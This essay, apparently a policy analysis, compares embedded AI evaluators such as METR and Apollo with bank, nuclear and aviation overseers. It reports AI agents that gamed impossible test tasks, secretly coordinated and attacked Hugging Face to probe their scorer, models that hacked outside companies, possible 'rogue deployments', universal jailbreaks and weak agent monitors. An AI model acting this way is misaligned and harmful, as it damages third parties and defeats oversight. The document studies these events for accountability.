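One advantage METR has over bank examiners is that the public can read its conclusions. Boero (2026), in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, reported that Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. Bank examiners have stronger powers but mostly report in secret, so outsiders often learn that an examiner missed something only when the bank is in trouble.

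The law also bars senior bank examiners from accepting pay from a bank for a year after they leave, if they spent at least two of their last twelve months of service examining it. No such law stops a METR evaluator from moving to Anthropic immediately.

### What examiners missed

Despite these powers, the examiners were timid. In 2009 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York asked David Beim, a finance professor at Columbia University, to examine its failures before the financial crisis. His *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision*, completed that year, described a staff that deferred to the banks and feared contradicting their own superiors. One employee told his team, "Within three weeks on the job, I saw the capture set in."

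Beim relied on interviews, and people who have just lived through a disaster may remember its causes as simpler than they were. He also had no comparison group of examiners who worked away from the banks. But New York Fed employees were criticising their own employer in a report it had commissioned, which makes their testimony more credible than a rival's complaint would be.

The case of Carmen Segarra suggests that the problem persisted after the report. The New York Fed hired her in October 2011, assigned her to Goldman Sachs and dismissed her in May 2012. She said her superiors had pressed her to soften her finding that Goldman had no adequate company-wide policy on conflicts of interest, and she released secret recordings of meetings. The New York Fed denied dismissing her over the finding, and a court threw out her lawsuit on legal grounds without deciding whose account was right. If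 her account is right, the New York Fed dismissed her to avoid a dispute with Goldman, even though Goldman had no power to remove her itself.

Having many examiners does not guarantee detection either. Roughly a hundred from the two agencies were working at JPMorgan Chase in 2012 when traders in its London office lost about $6 billion. METR's team at Anthropic was a small fraction of that size, which makes Gyges's complaint about staffing look more serious, but the JPMorgan case also shows that hiring more people is only a partial remedy.

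Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014) measured how much the choice of bank supervisor matters in *Inconsistent Regulators*. State and federal officials take turns examining many American banks on a fixed timetable, so the same bank faces both. The study found that federal supervisors lowered banks' ratings almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks in states with more lenient officials failed more often.

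Agarwal and his co-authors traced the leniency partly to state officials' concern for the local economy and partly to their having fewer resources. They found no evidence that the officials were lenient because they hoped for jobs in banking. This counts against Karpf's prediction that evaluators on low salaries will end up serving the companies that might hire them, but doesn't refute it, because a state official's chances of getting a banking job may differ from an evaluator's chances of getting a job at Anthropic.

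Nuclear inspectors have also had failures. At the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, leaking boric acid ate into the reactor's lid for years. When workers discovered the cavity in March 2002, it had gone through about six inches of steel, leaving only a thin stainless lining. Inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had been stationed at the plant throughout. The agency had the power to force the plant to shut down for an inspection by the end of 2001 and considered doing so, but agreed to let it run until February.

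### Boeing and the 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has never had enough engineers to check every part of a new airliner, so it authorises some of the manufacturer's employees to check parts of the design on its behalf. From 2009, Boeing chose and managed these employees under a broader form of delegation, so people who were supposed to act for the government depended on Boeing for their careers.

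Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases a faulty sensor triggered software that repeatedly pushed the plane's nose down. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed both Boeing and the FAA's oversight in its final report of September 2020, *The Design, Development and Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*.

The committee obtained a 2016 internal Boeing survey of the employees who acted for the FAA. Of those who replied, 39% had perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. The survey cannot show how many of them approved something they should have rejected. But it is a rare measurement of pressure on overseers taken before a disaster, so nobody was answering with a failure to explain.

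Missing information may have done more harm than pressure. Boeing had test data suggesting that a pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted activation of the software could lose the plane, and the committee found no evidence that Boeing had shared the data with the FAA. Boeing also made the software more powerful during development. The FAA officials who decided what pilots needed to know were unaware of the change when they agreed to leave the software out of the pilots' manual.

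According to the committee, the FAA's own managers also sided with Boeing against their specialists, who had wanted better protection for the MAX's rudder cables. This resembles what Beim heard in New York, where technical staff also sometimes saw the problem but their superiors gave way.

Two crashes are not enough to show how dangerous delegation is in general. Flying became much safer during the decades in which the FAA delegated work, and nobody knows whether the MAX crashes would have happened if government engineers had examined the whole plane. Congress kept delegation after the crashes, but a December 2020 law requires the FAA to approve the individual employees who act for it and prohibits companies from interfering with their work.

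### How much of this applies to METR

The bribery central to Gujarat's old system has no direct counterpart at METR, since Anthropic does not buy its reports, but the wish to be invited back remains. An auditor in Gujarat who reported honestly risked losing one factory among many, whereas METR could lose one of only a few developers worth studying. METR's work also leaves more room for unconscious bias, because its estimate of how fast Anthropic is improving its models could have come out very differently, while a dust reading is a single number that an engineer can check in ten days.

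The back-checks seem easier to copy than the random assignment. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment and 34 in the second, while only a handful of organisations can examine an advanced AI model in depth. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor needs time to learn a client's affairs. A second evaluator could repeat part of METR's work without changing how METR raises money, if the developer gave the second evaluator the same access. *Frontier AI Auditing* also calls for new ways of paying auditors and for terms that stop companies from shopping for lenient ones.

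The evidence on rating fees applies much more directly to evaluators that charge. Anthropic said in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that it and Accenture each expected to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years, and acknowledged that no settled system existed for funding independent evaluators. A sum that large gives Accenture a reason to stay on good terms with Anthropic. For METR, the study of Moody's shareholders is more relevant, because some of METR's money has come from people with stakes in Anthropic. But a shareholder can vote against a company's directors, while a donor can only stop giving, so any effect on METR is probably weaker.

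Reputation should restrain METR more than it restrains most accounting firms, because METR has little to offer donors except credible findings, and a single exposed whitewash could ruin it. But exposure may come late. Investors can eventually compare a bond's rating with whether the bond defaulted. If METR reports that the risk of losing control of a model is low and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether METR was right or lucky. Reputation is a better check on METR's measurements of what models can do, because other researchers can often test those once the models are on sale.

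The social pressure that Beim described could affect METR's team in almost the same way, since it comes from working among the people they are judging and does not depend on who pays. But METR's evaluators have fewer layers of management above them than Segarra did, and they can publish. Whether that makes up for lacking an examiner's legal powers depends on how much of a harsh report Anthropic would let the public read.

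METR is more independent than Boeing's overseers, who were Boeing employees. The better comparison is with the FAA officials who approved the pilots' manual. They worked for the government, took no money from Boeing and had legal authority, but they still made the wrong decision because nobody had told them that the software had changed. An evaluator at Anthropic could make the same mistake if the company's engineers failed to mention something, whether by accident or on purpose.

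## What evaluators can learn and publish when developers let them in

Evaluators without inside access to a developer usually lack information that its engineers have. Outside evaluators can test the models that OpenAI sells, but they need OpenAI's cooperation to study a model in training or read the records of an internal test that went wrong. Defenders of embedded evaluators argue that this knowledge is worth some loss of independence.

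### What a test before release misses

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes the case in detail. Until recently, outsiders mostly tested a model's final checkpoint, the saved copy a company is about to release. By then the model may have worked inside the company for a long time and could have done harm that no customer would see, such as tampering with its successor's training. Much of the danger also depends on the company's procedures. An evaluator with only the model cannot tell whether the company's monitors cover every agent, or what staff do when an agent behaves strangely. Apollo adds the familiar problem that models can recognise tests.

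The Hugging Face incident supports this argument. A research prototype that OpenAI used only internally led the attack, so a test before release would never have covered it. The other model involved was GPT-5.6 Sol, and METR had published a summary of its pre-release tests of Sol on 26 June, twelve days before the attack began, according to its *Updates*. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that both models were also running without the usual safeguards on OpenAI's public products.

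But access alone would not have been enough. OpenAI's own staff had full access, and the company still took a week to learn what its agents had done. The attack peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had broken in, and OpenAI contacted it the next day as a worried customer, asking whether OpenAI's data was safe. OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents only on 20 July, after an internal alarm.

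Hugging Face, the victim, was the first organisation to notice the attack, although it had no access to OpenAI. It could not find out why the agents had attacked, because OpenAI held the records of their reasoning. OpenAI conceded that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner. An embedded evaluator might have missed the attack too, but someone whose only job is to look for trouble has a better chance of noticing it than a researcher trying to finish a test.

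### What the agreements allow

Under the arrangement Anthropic announced on 15 October, six METR employees work with company equipment and internal tools. The stated aim is for evaluators to understand a developer's systems as well as the developer does. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The company was in early talks with several more organisations, including Hugging Face.

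OpenAI's agreements of mid-November give each evaluator a more limited task. Six people from Apollo will spend four months examining four claims:

1. Training did not encourage models to work covertly against their developers.
2. Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
3. Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
4. A model's reasoning would give it away if it tried.

METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn a reward. OpenAI chose the run, but METR decides what to look for in it. OpenAI also signed agreements with Transluce and Goodfire.

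| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | METR at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Company equipment, workspace and internal tools for six people | Selected models and checkpoints, relevant training data, monitoring systems and researchers | Checkpoints, training and test records, and monitoring records from one training run |
| Scope | Assessments of the risks from Anthropic's models | The four claims about covert behaviour | Misbehaviour in that run, including what OpenAI's own tests may have missed |
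| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow redactions | OpenAI can ask to remove confidential material, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | OpenAI can redact confidential material |
| Publication | METR publishes, and Anthropic has no veto | Apollo publishes two reports, and OpenAI can request a delay | METR publishes, and OpenAI can request a delay |
| Ending | Anthropic takes part voluntarily and can withdraw | The pilot lasts four months | OpenAI describes this as a first phase |

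No law requires either company to continue. Gyges's objection that Anthropic can revoke METR's authority therefore still stands, despite the October promise of no veto. An evaluator may publish a harsh report freely and then lose its place inside the company. Apollo's fixed term has a different drawback, because Apollo will be writing its reports around the time OpenAI decides whether to invite it back.

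According to the announcement that Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo also agreed not to publish information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Suppose an engineer mentions that her team switched off a monitor for a weekend. Apollo can report this if it can confirm it from the company's logs. If there are no logs and OpenAI refuses to confirm the story, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits its conclusions, but it has to leave out what the engineer said.

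This condition has a reasonable purpose, since an engineer may be mistaken or repeating gossip. But one of the main advantages of working in the building is that employees talk freely, and the condition gives OpenAI the most control over facts that nobody wrote down.

Goodfire's agreement is the furthest from an outside check. Its researchers will study what happens inside OpenAI's models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, though they will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. The refusal suggests that Goodfire values its independence, but it may expect another offer.

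### May 2026: agents inside four companies

These agreements are too new to judge by their results, but METR has already published several reports based on private access. The broadest, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed whether AI agents working inside a developer might deliberately cause harm there. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' chains of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers. METR also saw unpublished information about how the companies used these models, and surveyed 349 technical researchers, engineers and managers about their use of AI at work.

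METR organised its findings under means, motive and opportunity. The main result, according to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), was that agents inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge.

No developer would choose to advertise that conclusion, but METR stated it about AI companies in general, so no single company was embarrassed. That makes a joint report easier to publish but less useful to someone who wants to know which of the four companies has the worst problem. METR gave each company a private report on its own models. The companies then decided which non-public evidence METR could disclose but, in METR's words, "had no editorial control". METR added that, except where the report said so, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions.

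About seven weeks after METR published the report, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. METR had warned of the same general danger but had not predicted that attack. OpenAI may well have taken the warning seriously despite the attack, since better monitoring takes time to build, but the arrangement did not require it to respond.

### August 2026: the Hugging Face investigation

On 29 July, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions for an investigation of the attack. The questions included which models took part, what instructions the agents had received, how they had reasoned, and whether they had cooperated or concealed what they were doing. OpenAI asked METR to add the last question, on whether ExploitGym, the hacking test the agents were taking, had contributed to their behaviour. Two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, then spent six days at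 OpenAI over three visits.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes about 1,200 agents that should have been working separately but had found a way to exchange messages. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had received tasks that were impossible to solve. Within hours they had found a way to produce the right answers without doing the tasks, but they believed the scoring software would also check how they had got those answers. They attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

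The agents already had the answers when they carried out the attack, though many press accounts had described it as a way of cheating on the test, which could easily have led readers to assume that the agents were after the answers. The agents also expected the scorer to make a check that OpenAI's version did not make. Only someone who had read the agents' reasoning could have found this out, so the investigation is good evidence for the value of access.

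It also shows how much depends on which records a company provides. For the first two visits, OpenAI supplied about 285 transcripts that it had found by searching for signs of intrusion, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. After METR pointed out that these were incomplete, OpenAI provided 1,196 transcripts selected more broadly, some of which overlapped with the first set. METR then checked for remaining gaps by taking 100 random messages and trying to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that it now had records of the vast majority of the relevant activity.

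If METR had stopped after the planned two days, it would have published a less detailed and less accurate report. For example, the investigators first thought one word in the messages referred to a phase of a project, and learned only on their last visit that it was an agent's name.

The transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens, were too long for three people to read, so METR gave much of the reading to AI agents. It considered their judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. It reported no sign that Sol had covered for the other agents, but a check with another company's model would have been reassuring. Such a check would also have helped guard against mistakes Sol may have missed because it makes the same kind itself.

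METR took no fee from OpenAI but used free computing that it valued at roughly $400,000, one of the gifts that its critics worry about. METR used the computing to analyse OpenAI's records and run experiments, so the gift mostly supported the investigation itself.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information. It allowed METR to quote only thirty passages of the agents' reasoning, although METR's private report had more than a hundred, so METR had to paraphrase some of the others. METR also could not run the prototype that had led the attack, because OpenAI had shut it down and restricted access to it. METR stated that OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report noted. OpenAI published its own account on the same day and said that it had improved its monitoring and was strengthening the isolation of models under test.

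### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic periodically publishes risk reports arguing that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. METR reviews parts of these reports with access to unpublished Anthropic material. In one section of the February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research. METR (2026) replied in May that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

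METR objected in particular to a survey of Anthropic's staff about how they used the model. The sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and Anthropic's summary had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because other evidence had since appeared, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any important field. The tests are better evidence than the absence of reports, since a company that had automated its research might keep quiet about it.

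Anthropic planned to revise its public report in response to METR's review. METR published its original review alongside an updated one and recommended the original, so readers could see what it had thought before Anthropic made any corrections. Other evaluators could easily do the same. Otherwise, a company can correct its report before publication and leave readers with a criticism that no longer seems to match it.

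On 20 October, METR published its review of the next report's section on misalignment in high-stakes settings. Anthropic could have vetoed this review but left it untouched. Five days earlier, Anthropic had announced that METR's embedded team would work without a veto, which shows how much terms can differ between projects at the same company.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed on 5 November and covered another part of that August report. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models had been low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold, which Anthropic had set in advance as a sign of growing danger.

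METR had read both the public and private versions of the August report, which differed on how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below two and called it more likely too high than too low. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version also said the true factor might plausibly be above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's own indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

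METR's comparison of Anthropic's public sentence with the private version is probably the best single argument for letting evaluators in. The public sentence was not false, but it sounded more confident than the private one, and nobody without access to both could have known that. METR found no scandal, but it told the public that Anthropic had chosen the more comfortable wording, as companies often do.

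### November 2026: how fast Anthropic is improving its models

On the same day, METR published its largest assessment of Anthropic, a study of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. According to Bot Mutiny, the team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed staff about fifteen times and examined internal data on test scores, computing, staff numbers and AI use.

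The estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before rests largely on an index that combines scores on many tests. METR calculated that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had between March 2024 and then. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.5 to 2.8, and other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the recent acceleration, but stressed that this figure was very uncertain.

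METR got a lower figure, 1.4, when it included other developers' models, and it offered two explanations. The index may have understated Anthropic's earlier progress, which would make the later rise look too steep, or Anthropic may tune its models less closely to such tests than its competitors do. If the first explanation is right, part of the apparent acceleration is measurement error.

To choose between them, a reader would need to see the evidence, but METR could not publish most of what it had found most informative. Anthropic said its redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. It made these disclosures at the top of the report and added a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. But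 it wrote that some redactions were hard even to describe without revealing what they covered.

Anthropic's word "narrow" is therefore debatable, because its redactions had a limited purpose but removed most of the strongest evidence. METR also said that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it. Outside scientists could have contributed most by helping to interpret and combine this evidence, but the redactions kept it from them.

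Anthropic's reason deserves some weight, because if Amodei is right that AI research is already moving too fast, publishing the methods that speed it up would make the problem worse. But the same redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and readers cannot tell which motive led to a particular redaction. Evaluators can also leak secrets. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen a key to publicly available models and later probed its systems, though it believed they had reached nothing sensitive. A second evaluator with the same access could say whether the redactions were necessary without revealing anything to competitors.

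### Access and evidence

Twelve days after Amodei and Altman promised evaluators employee-like access, the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, published *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026). The article asks how to make sure that the results are useful, now that companies have agreed to let evaluators in. The public learns something from this access only if an evaluator asks a good question, gets the right records and can report the answer.

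When Anthropic let METR in, Irene Solaiman, who leads policy at Hugging Face, similarly said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes. METR's work on the Hugging Face incident is hard to repeat because OpenAI has restricted access to the main model and other researchers do not have the transcripts. The November calculation would be easier to repeat if Anthropic released the scores behind it.

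Ajeya Cotra, one of the METR employees who investigated the Hugging Face attack, argued in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), an essay written in a personal capacity, that it is too early to talk of "verifying" or "auditing" what companies say about losing control of AI. Accountants can check a company's books because accounting has rules, but there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system would try to escape human control. Companies' claims about this risk are also too vague for anyone to confirm or refute. Cotra therefore thinks that third parties should behave more like scientists, forming hypotheses about the risk, gathering evidence and publishing as much of it as possible.

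She expects three benefits from publication. Companies rarely share details with competitors in private, for social and legal reasons, so they learn how others manage risks mainly from what is published. Publication also allows scientists outside the industry, who gain less from faster development than a company's employees do, to help set standards. Finally, it lets other people judge the evaluators, because nobody can tell whether METR investigated carefully or went easy on the developer if it publishes only a verdict.

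An evaluator's ties to a developer matter less when readers can check its evidence. Suppose an evaluator has friends at Anthropic, takes free tokens and hopes to return next year. If its report sets out the evidence, even a hostile reader can check whether the conclusion follows. If Anthropic has removed the evidence, the reader has to trust the evaluator's judgement. Redactions therefore make conflicts of interest more serious, even when the company has good reasons to redact.

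Cotra admits that complete openness is impossible. METR described its methods in the August report but did not share its code or the instructions it gave to the AI agents that helped with the analysis. She thinks a careful reader of that report can interpret the incident about as well as she can. This seems a little optimistic, because a reader sees only the thirty quotations, the paraphrases and METR's summaries of the rest. But the August report comes much closer to her ideal than the November one, for which METR's team had eleven weeks at Anthropic but could publish only a minority of its best evidence.

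The comparison suggests that the public does not always learn more when an evaluator gets deeper access. An evaluator with longer access is likely to see more trade secrets, and its conclusions may depend on them. METR might inform the public better by spending part of its time on questions whose answers a company would let it publish in full, even if those questions are less important. But if it worked only on such questions, companies would in effect be choosing its research topics.

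### What the incident report left out

Marcus blamed the Hugging Face attack on poor precautions by people at OpenAI. METR's August report could not confirm or refute this, because METR and OpenAI had agreed to leave the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards out of the investigation. They also excluded the extent of the breach, OpenAI's own inquiry and its planned repairs. METR therefore did not examine who had approved the test, whether anyone had warned that the agents might get out, or why nobody acted on the early signals.

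Forlini noticed that OpenAI's own report omitted the exact instructions researchers had given the agents and contained less technical detail than the account Hugging Face had published a month earlier. METR did have a question about those instructions, so the outside investigation covered at least one subject that the company's report left vague.

The restriction is serious because the agents' reasoning explains only part of the incident. The House committee that investigated the 737 MAX examined Boeing's managers as well as its software, and the managers' decisions mattered a great deal. An account that begins with the agents' reasoning can easily leave readers thinking the agents were the whole problem.

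On 28 July, the day before it agreed to OpenAI's terms, METR described a more ambitious investigation. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators to be able to run every model involved, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier incidents. For a more thorough inquiry, it suggested removing parts of the training data to see how the model's behaviour changed. OpenAI provided the transcripts and let METR speak with nine researchers, but did not provide the main model or the training data. METR did not investigate how the behaviour arose in training or whether it was part of a wider pattern.

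METR replies that a narrower investigation can give the public the basic facts sooner. This is persuasive for the first weeks after the incident, when OpenAI was still working out what had happened and its engineers had little time to spare. The agreed period also had a natural end, since the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place on 13 July. But the agents compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after that date, and the agreement did not cover this. METR's reply would be stronger if a second investigation had followed and covered the decisions of OpenAI's managers.

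An organisation that specialises in how models behave may also be the wrong one to investigate managers, because that takes people who can read board papers and question executives. Under Apollo's terms, an evaluator who learned about such a decision from an employee could not publish it without OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof.

### What unwelcome findings prove about bias

METR has told the public that four companies' agents might be able to go rogue, that one of Anthropic's risk reports did not support its conclusion, and that Anthropic's public wording was more reassuring than its private estimate. METR's *Updates* lists two more examples from 2026. In March, a METR employee tested some of the systems that Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents, and in October, a METR employee and a Redwood Research employee tested OpenAI's. Both tests found previously unknown weaknesses.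 These results are evidence against the view that METR simply publishes what developers want.

They are weaker evidence against a milder bias. Suppose a fair evaluator publishes serious criticism after nine assessments in ten, while a timid one, which softens only its worst findings, does so after six in ten. The numbers are invented. A reader starts out thinking that METR is equally likely to be either kind, and then reads one critical report. The chance that METR is fair rises from 50% only to

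0.9 / (0.9 + 0.6) = 60%.

If the alternative is instead an evaluator that criticises anyone after only, say, one assessment in ten, the same report raises the chance to 90%. A critical report is strong evidence that an evaluator isn't obedient but weak evidence that it isn't timid, because timid evaluators also publish a good deal of criticism.

How much a finding hurts the company also matters. A developer has good reason to want to know about a weakness in its monitoring, which it can repair before an agent exploits it. A report that AI is speeding up research may even please investors. METR faulted Anthropic's reasoning in May and questioned its early warning threshold in November, but both times it agreed that the risk of a catastrophe was low. METR may have agreed because the risk was low. Having to dispute a company's main conclusion just before an expensive release would be a harder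 test of METR's willingness to criticize.

The best evidence of pressure is METR's own note to its August report. METR wrote that its work relies on strong working relationships with companies, and that it had known the report might discourage developers from inviting investigators after future incidents. It admitted that "these considerations impacted judgment calls we made" during drafting, editing and redaction, but stood by its substantive claims and conclusions.

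The critics had predicted almost exactly this. METR's motive was more public-spirited than just keeping its own access, since it was also thinking of investigations that others might carry out, but the effect on a report can be the same. METR also changed the report's structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after OpenAI commented on it. Many of these changes may have been improvements, as in ordinary editing, but changes in emphasis and tone can make a report less alarming even when all its facts stay the same.

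METR deserves credit for admitting this in print, which few auditors would do. But readers cannot tell from the admission which judgement calls were affected or by how much. To find out, a reviewer chosen by neither METR nor OpenAI could compare the published report with the earlier versions METR wrote for OpenAI, including the one with more than a hundred quotations, and report what had changed.

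## Evaluators chosen, paid or required by government

A reviewer chosen by neither side could settle some of the doubts about METR's reports, and several governments have begun to require such reviewers or consider requiring them. Their schemes differ in who selects the evaluator, who pays, who grants access to the developer's systems, and what happens after a bad result. A developer that invites an embedded evaluator controls at least three of these, since it chooses the evaluator, grants it access and decides what to do about its findings. A law can take away one of these powers and leave the developer with the rest.

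### A public evaluator without legal powers

The UK government funds its AI Security Institute, so the institute doesn't need fees from developers or donations from their shareholders. The institute tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI and judged it the most capable model in the world at individual hacking tasks, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026). The model could complete a simulated attack on a corporate network in 32 steps, a task that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours.

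OpenAI planned to release a version of the model to the public with safeguards that make it refuse dangerous requests from ordinary users. The institute's experts took six hours to find a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for almost any request. OpenAI said it had fixed the problem, and that its own campaigns with outside testers had confirmed that the launch version blocked every verified serious jailbreak. But the institute could not properly test the final version of the safeguards. Transformer accepted that they might work well but objected that the public had only OpenAI's word for it. OpenAI also had no duty to follow the institute's advice.

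METR's predecessor had similar trouble in 2023 because it never received the final version of GPT-4. This difficulty is partly inherent in testing. If an evaluator finds a serious fault, a responsible company changes the product, and the evaluator's results then describe a version that nobody will use. A law could solve this by giving the evaluator a fixed number of days with the final version before release. A developer racing its competitors is unlikely to offer this voluntarily, because it would take time.

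The institute's financial independence from OpenAI did not help here. It could find the first jailbreak because OpenAI had given it access, and it had no legal right to check the fix before the release.

### Audits that the law requires

Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the law will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission an independent audit every year and publish a summary of it, as MINT Research reports.

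The developer will still choose and pay its auditor, as factories in Gujarat did under the old system that produced so many false readings. Illinois requires a public summary, and a developer whose auditor missed something obvious would face awkward questions. But a developer with four candidates can still ask each how it would approach the audit and choose the most lenient.

An audit's value depends as much on the standard as on the auditor. AVERI, an auditing institute, endorsed an Illinois bill that Transformer described as a check on whether companies follow their own safety policies. An auditor can do this check well and correctly report that a company has followed its policy, even if the policy is weak.

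The White House has asked for something looser than what Illinois has. In early December, the six companies that signed the September accord agreed to hire external auditors by the end of the month, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). They are also to form internal safety teams and announce a timetable for technical controls by then. They have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee by the same date.

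The promises remain voluntary, and Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. The order of the other deadlines is also odd. An audit compares something with a stated standard, but the companies will hire their auditors a month before they must have the standards, which they will write themselves.

### Licensed verification organisations

Another approach is for the state to decide which private organisations qualify as evaluators. Legislators call them independent verification organisations. In September 2026, California became the first state to create a framework for them, with SB 813. An organisation can earn the state's designation by showing expertise, independence and documented methods. Kalkar and colleagues note that the law does not require any developer to use one. A companion law makes AI auditors register with the state by 2029. Virginia has told a state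 commission to study whether such organisations would be useful, and an Ohio bill would offer them a voluntary licence.

Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for licensing in *AI labs shouldn’t be allowed to grade their own homework*. After the attack on Hugging Face, Anthropic searched its own records and found that its models had broken into three outside companies months earlier, because a contractor had accidentally connected a test environment to the internet. The models had stolen data in one case and planted malware in another. Freedman and Hadfield say the public knows about these incidents only because the companies chose to disclose them. This is a fair description of the Anthropic incident, which nobody had detected at the time, but it overstates the case for the OpenAI incident, since Hugging Face had noticed and announced the break-in itself.

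They expect licensing to create a market that would give evaluators steady work, draw more engineers into the field and give insurers a trusted basis for pricing the risk of a catastrophe. Freedman has an interest in this, since he runs Fathom, an organisation that promotes the idea. A market would also have drawbacks, because developers would be the evaluators' customers.

Licensing could still make an evaluator more willing to publish. In the model used earlier, an evaluator publishes a critical report if *g*, its gain in reputation, is greater than *pV*, its expected loss of access. Suppose the state can also revoke the licence of an evaluator that hides a finding. Let *L* be the value of the licence and *q* the probability that the state discovers the omission. The evaluator now publishes when

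*g* + *qL* > *pV*.

With the invented numbers from before, *g* is 3 and *pV* is 5, so an evaluator without a licence keeps quiet. If it has a licence worth 30 and the chance of discovery is one in ten, the left side rises to 6 and it publishes. If nobody checks its work, *q* is zero and the licence makes no difference. A licensing law therefore needs somebody to repeat some of the evaluations.

*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a body that could do this, an "auditor of auditors" modeled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which Congress created after the Enron scandal to inspect accounting firms. The government would approve the body's standards, and the body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. The paper also recommends a waiting period for people who move between developers and auditors in either direction.

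There is less agreement on who should pay. Brundage has suggested that developers pay into a common pool or, as he put it on X, that they "can pay but not select" their auditors. The second rule would be closer to what the researchers did in Gujarat than anything Illinois requires, but whoever selected the auditors would become the obvious target for lobbying.

### How much an audit can establish

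The four levels in *Frontier AI Auditing* are meant to tell readers how much an approved auditor has seen, which can vary widely. At the first level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. The paper considers this the best of current practice and recommends it as a minimum for all advanced AI. At the second, the auditor sees more private information, takes less on trust and examines the company as a whole, including its security and how it makes decisions. The paper calls for the leading developers to reach this level soon.

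At the highest level, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it about anything important. Neither this level nor the third is yet technically or organisationally feasible. Unless the methods improve quickly, the audits that Illinois requires in 2028 will therefore have to use the lower levels.

Two further recommendations would help with models that change every few weeks. Auditors should state the conditions under which a conclusion holds, and the conclusion should lapse when those conditions change. Kalkar and colleagues add that a finding should cover only one version of a model in one particular use. A good result at drafting emails is no reason to trust the same model to screen job applicants.

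### Testing Gemini without showing Google the questions

Evaluators and developers have long had a practical reason to distrust each other. If an evaluator sends its questions to a model over the internet, the developer can read them, and they may end up in the next model's training data. That model would then do well because it had seen the test. The evaluator could avoid this by running the model on its own computers, but it would need the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), which developers guard closely.

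In the summer of 2026, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), which Brundage leads, tested a way round this problem on Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) compares the problem to an exam whose questions the student has seen in advance. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains the method, which depends on a secure enclave, a computer whose chips encrypt everything in memory so that even the company that owns the machine cannot read it. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign a fingerprint of the software it is running. Anyone who knows the correct fingerprint can tell whether someone has changed the software.

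The procedure runs as follows:

1. Google prepares the model's weights and the code that runs the model. The evaluator prepares its questions and the code that analyses the answers.
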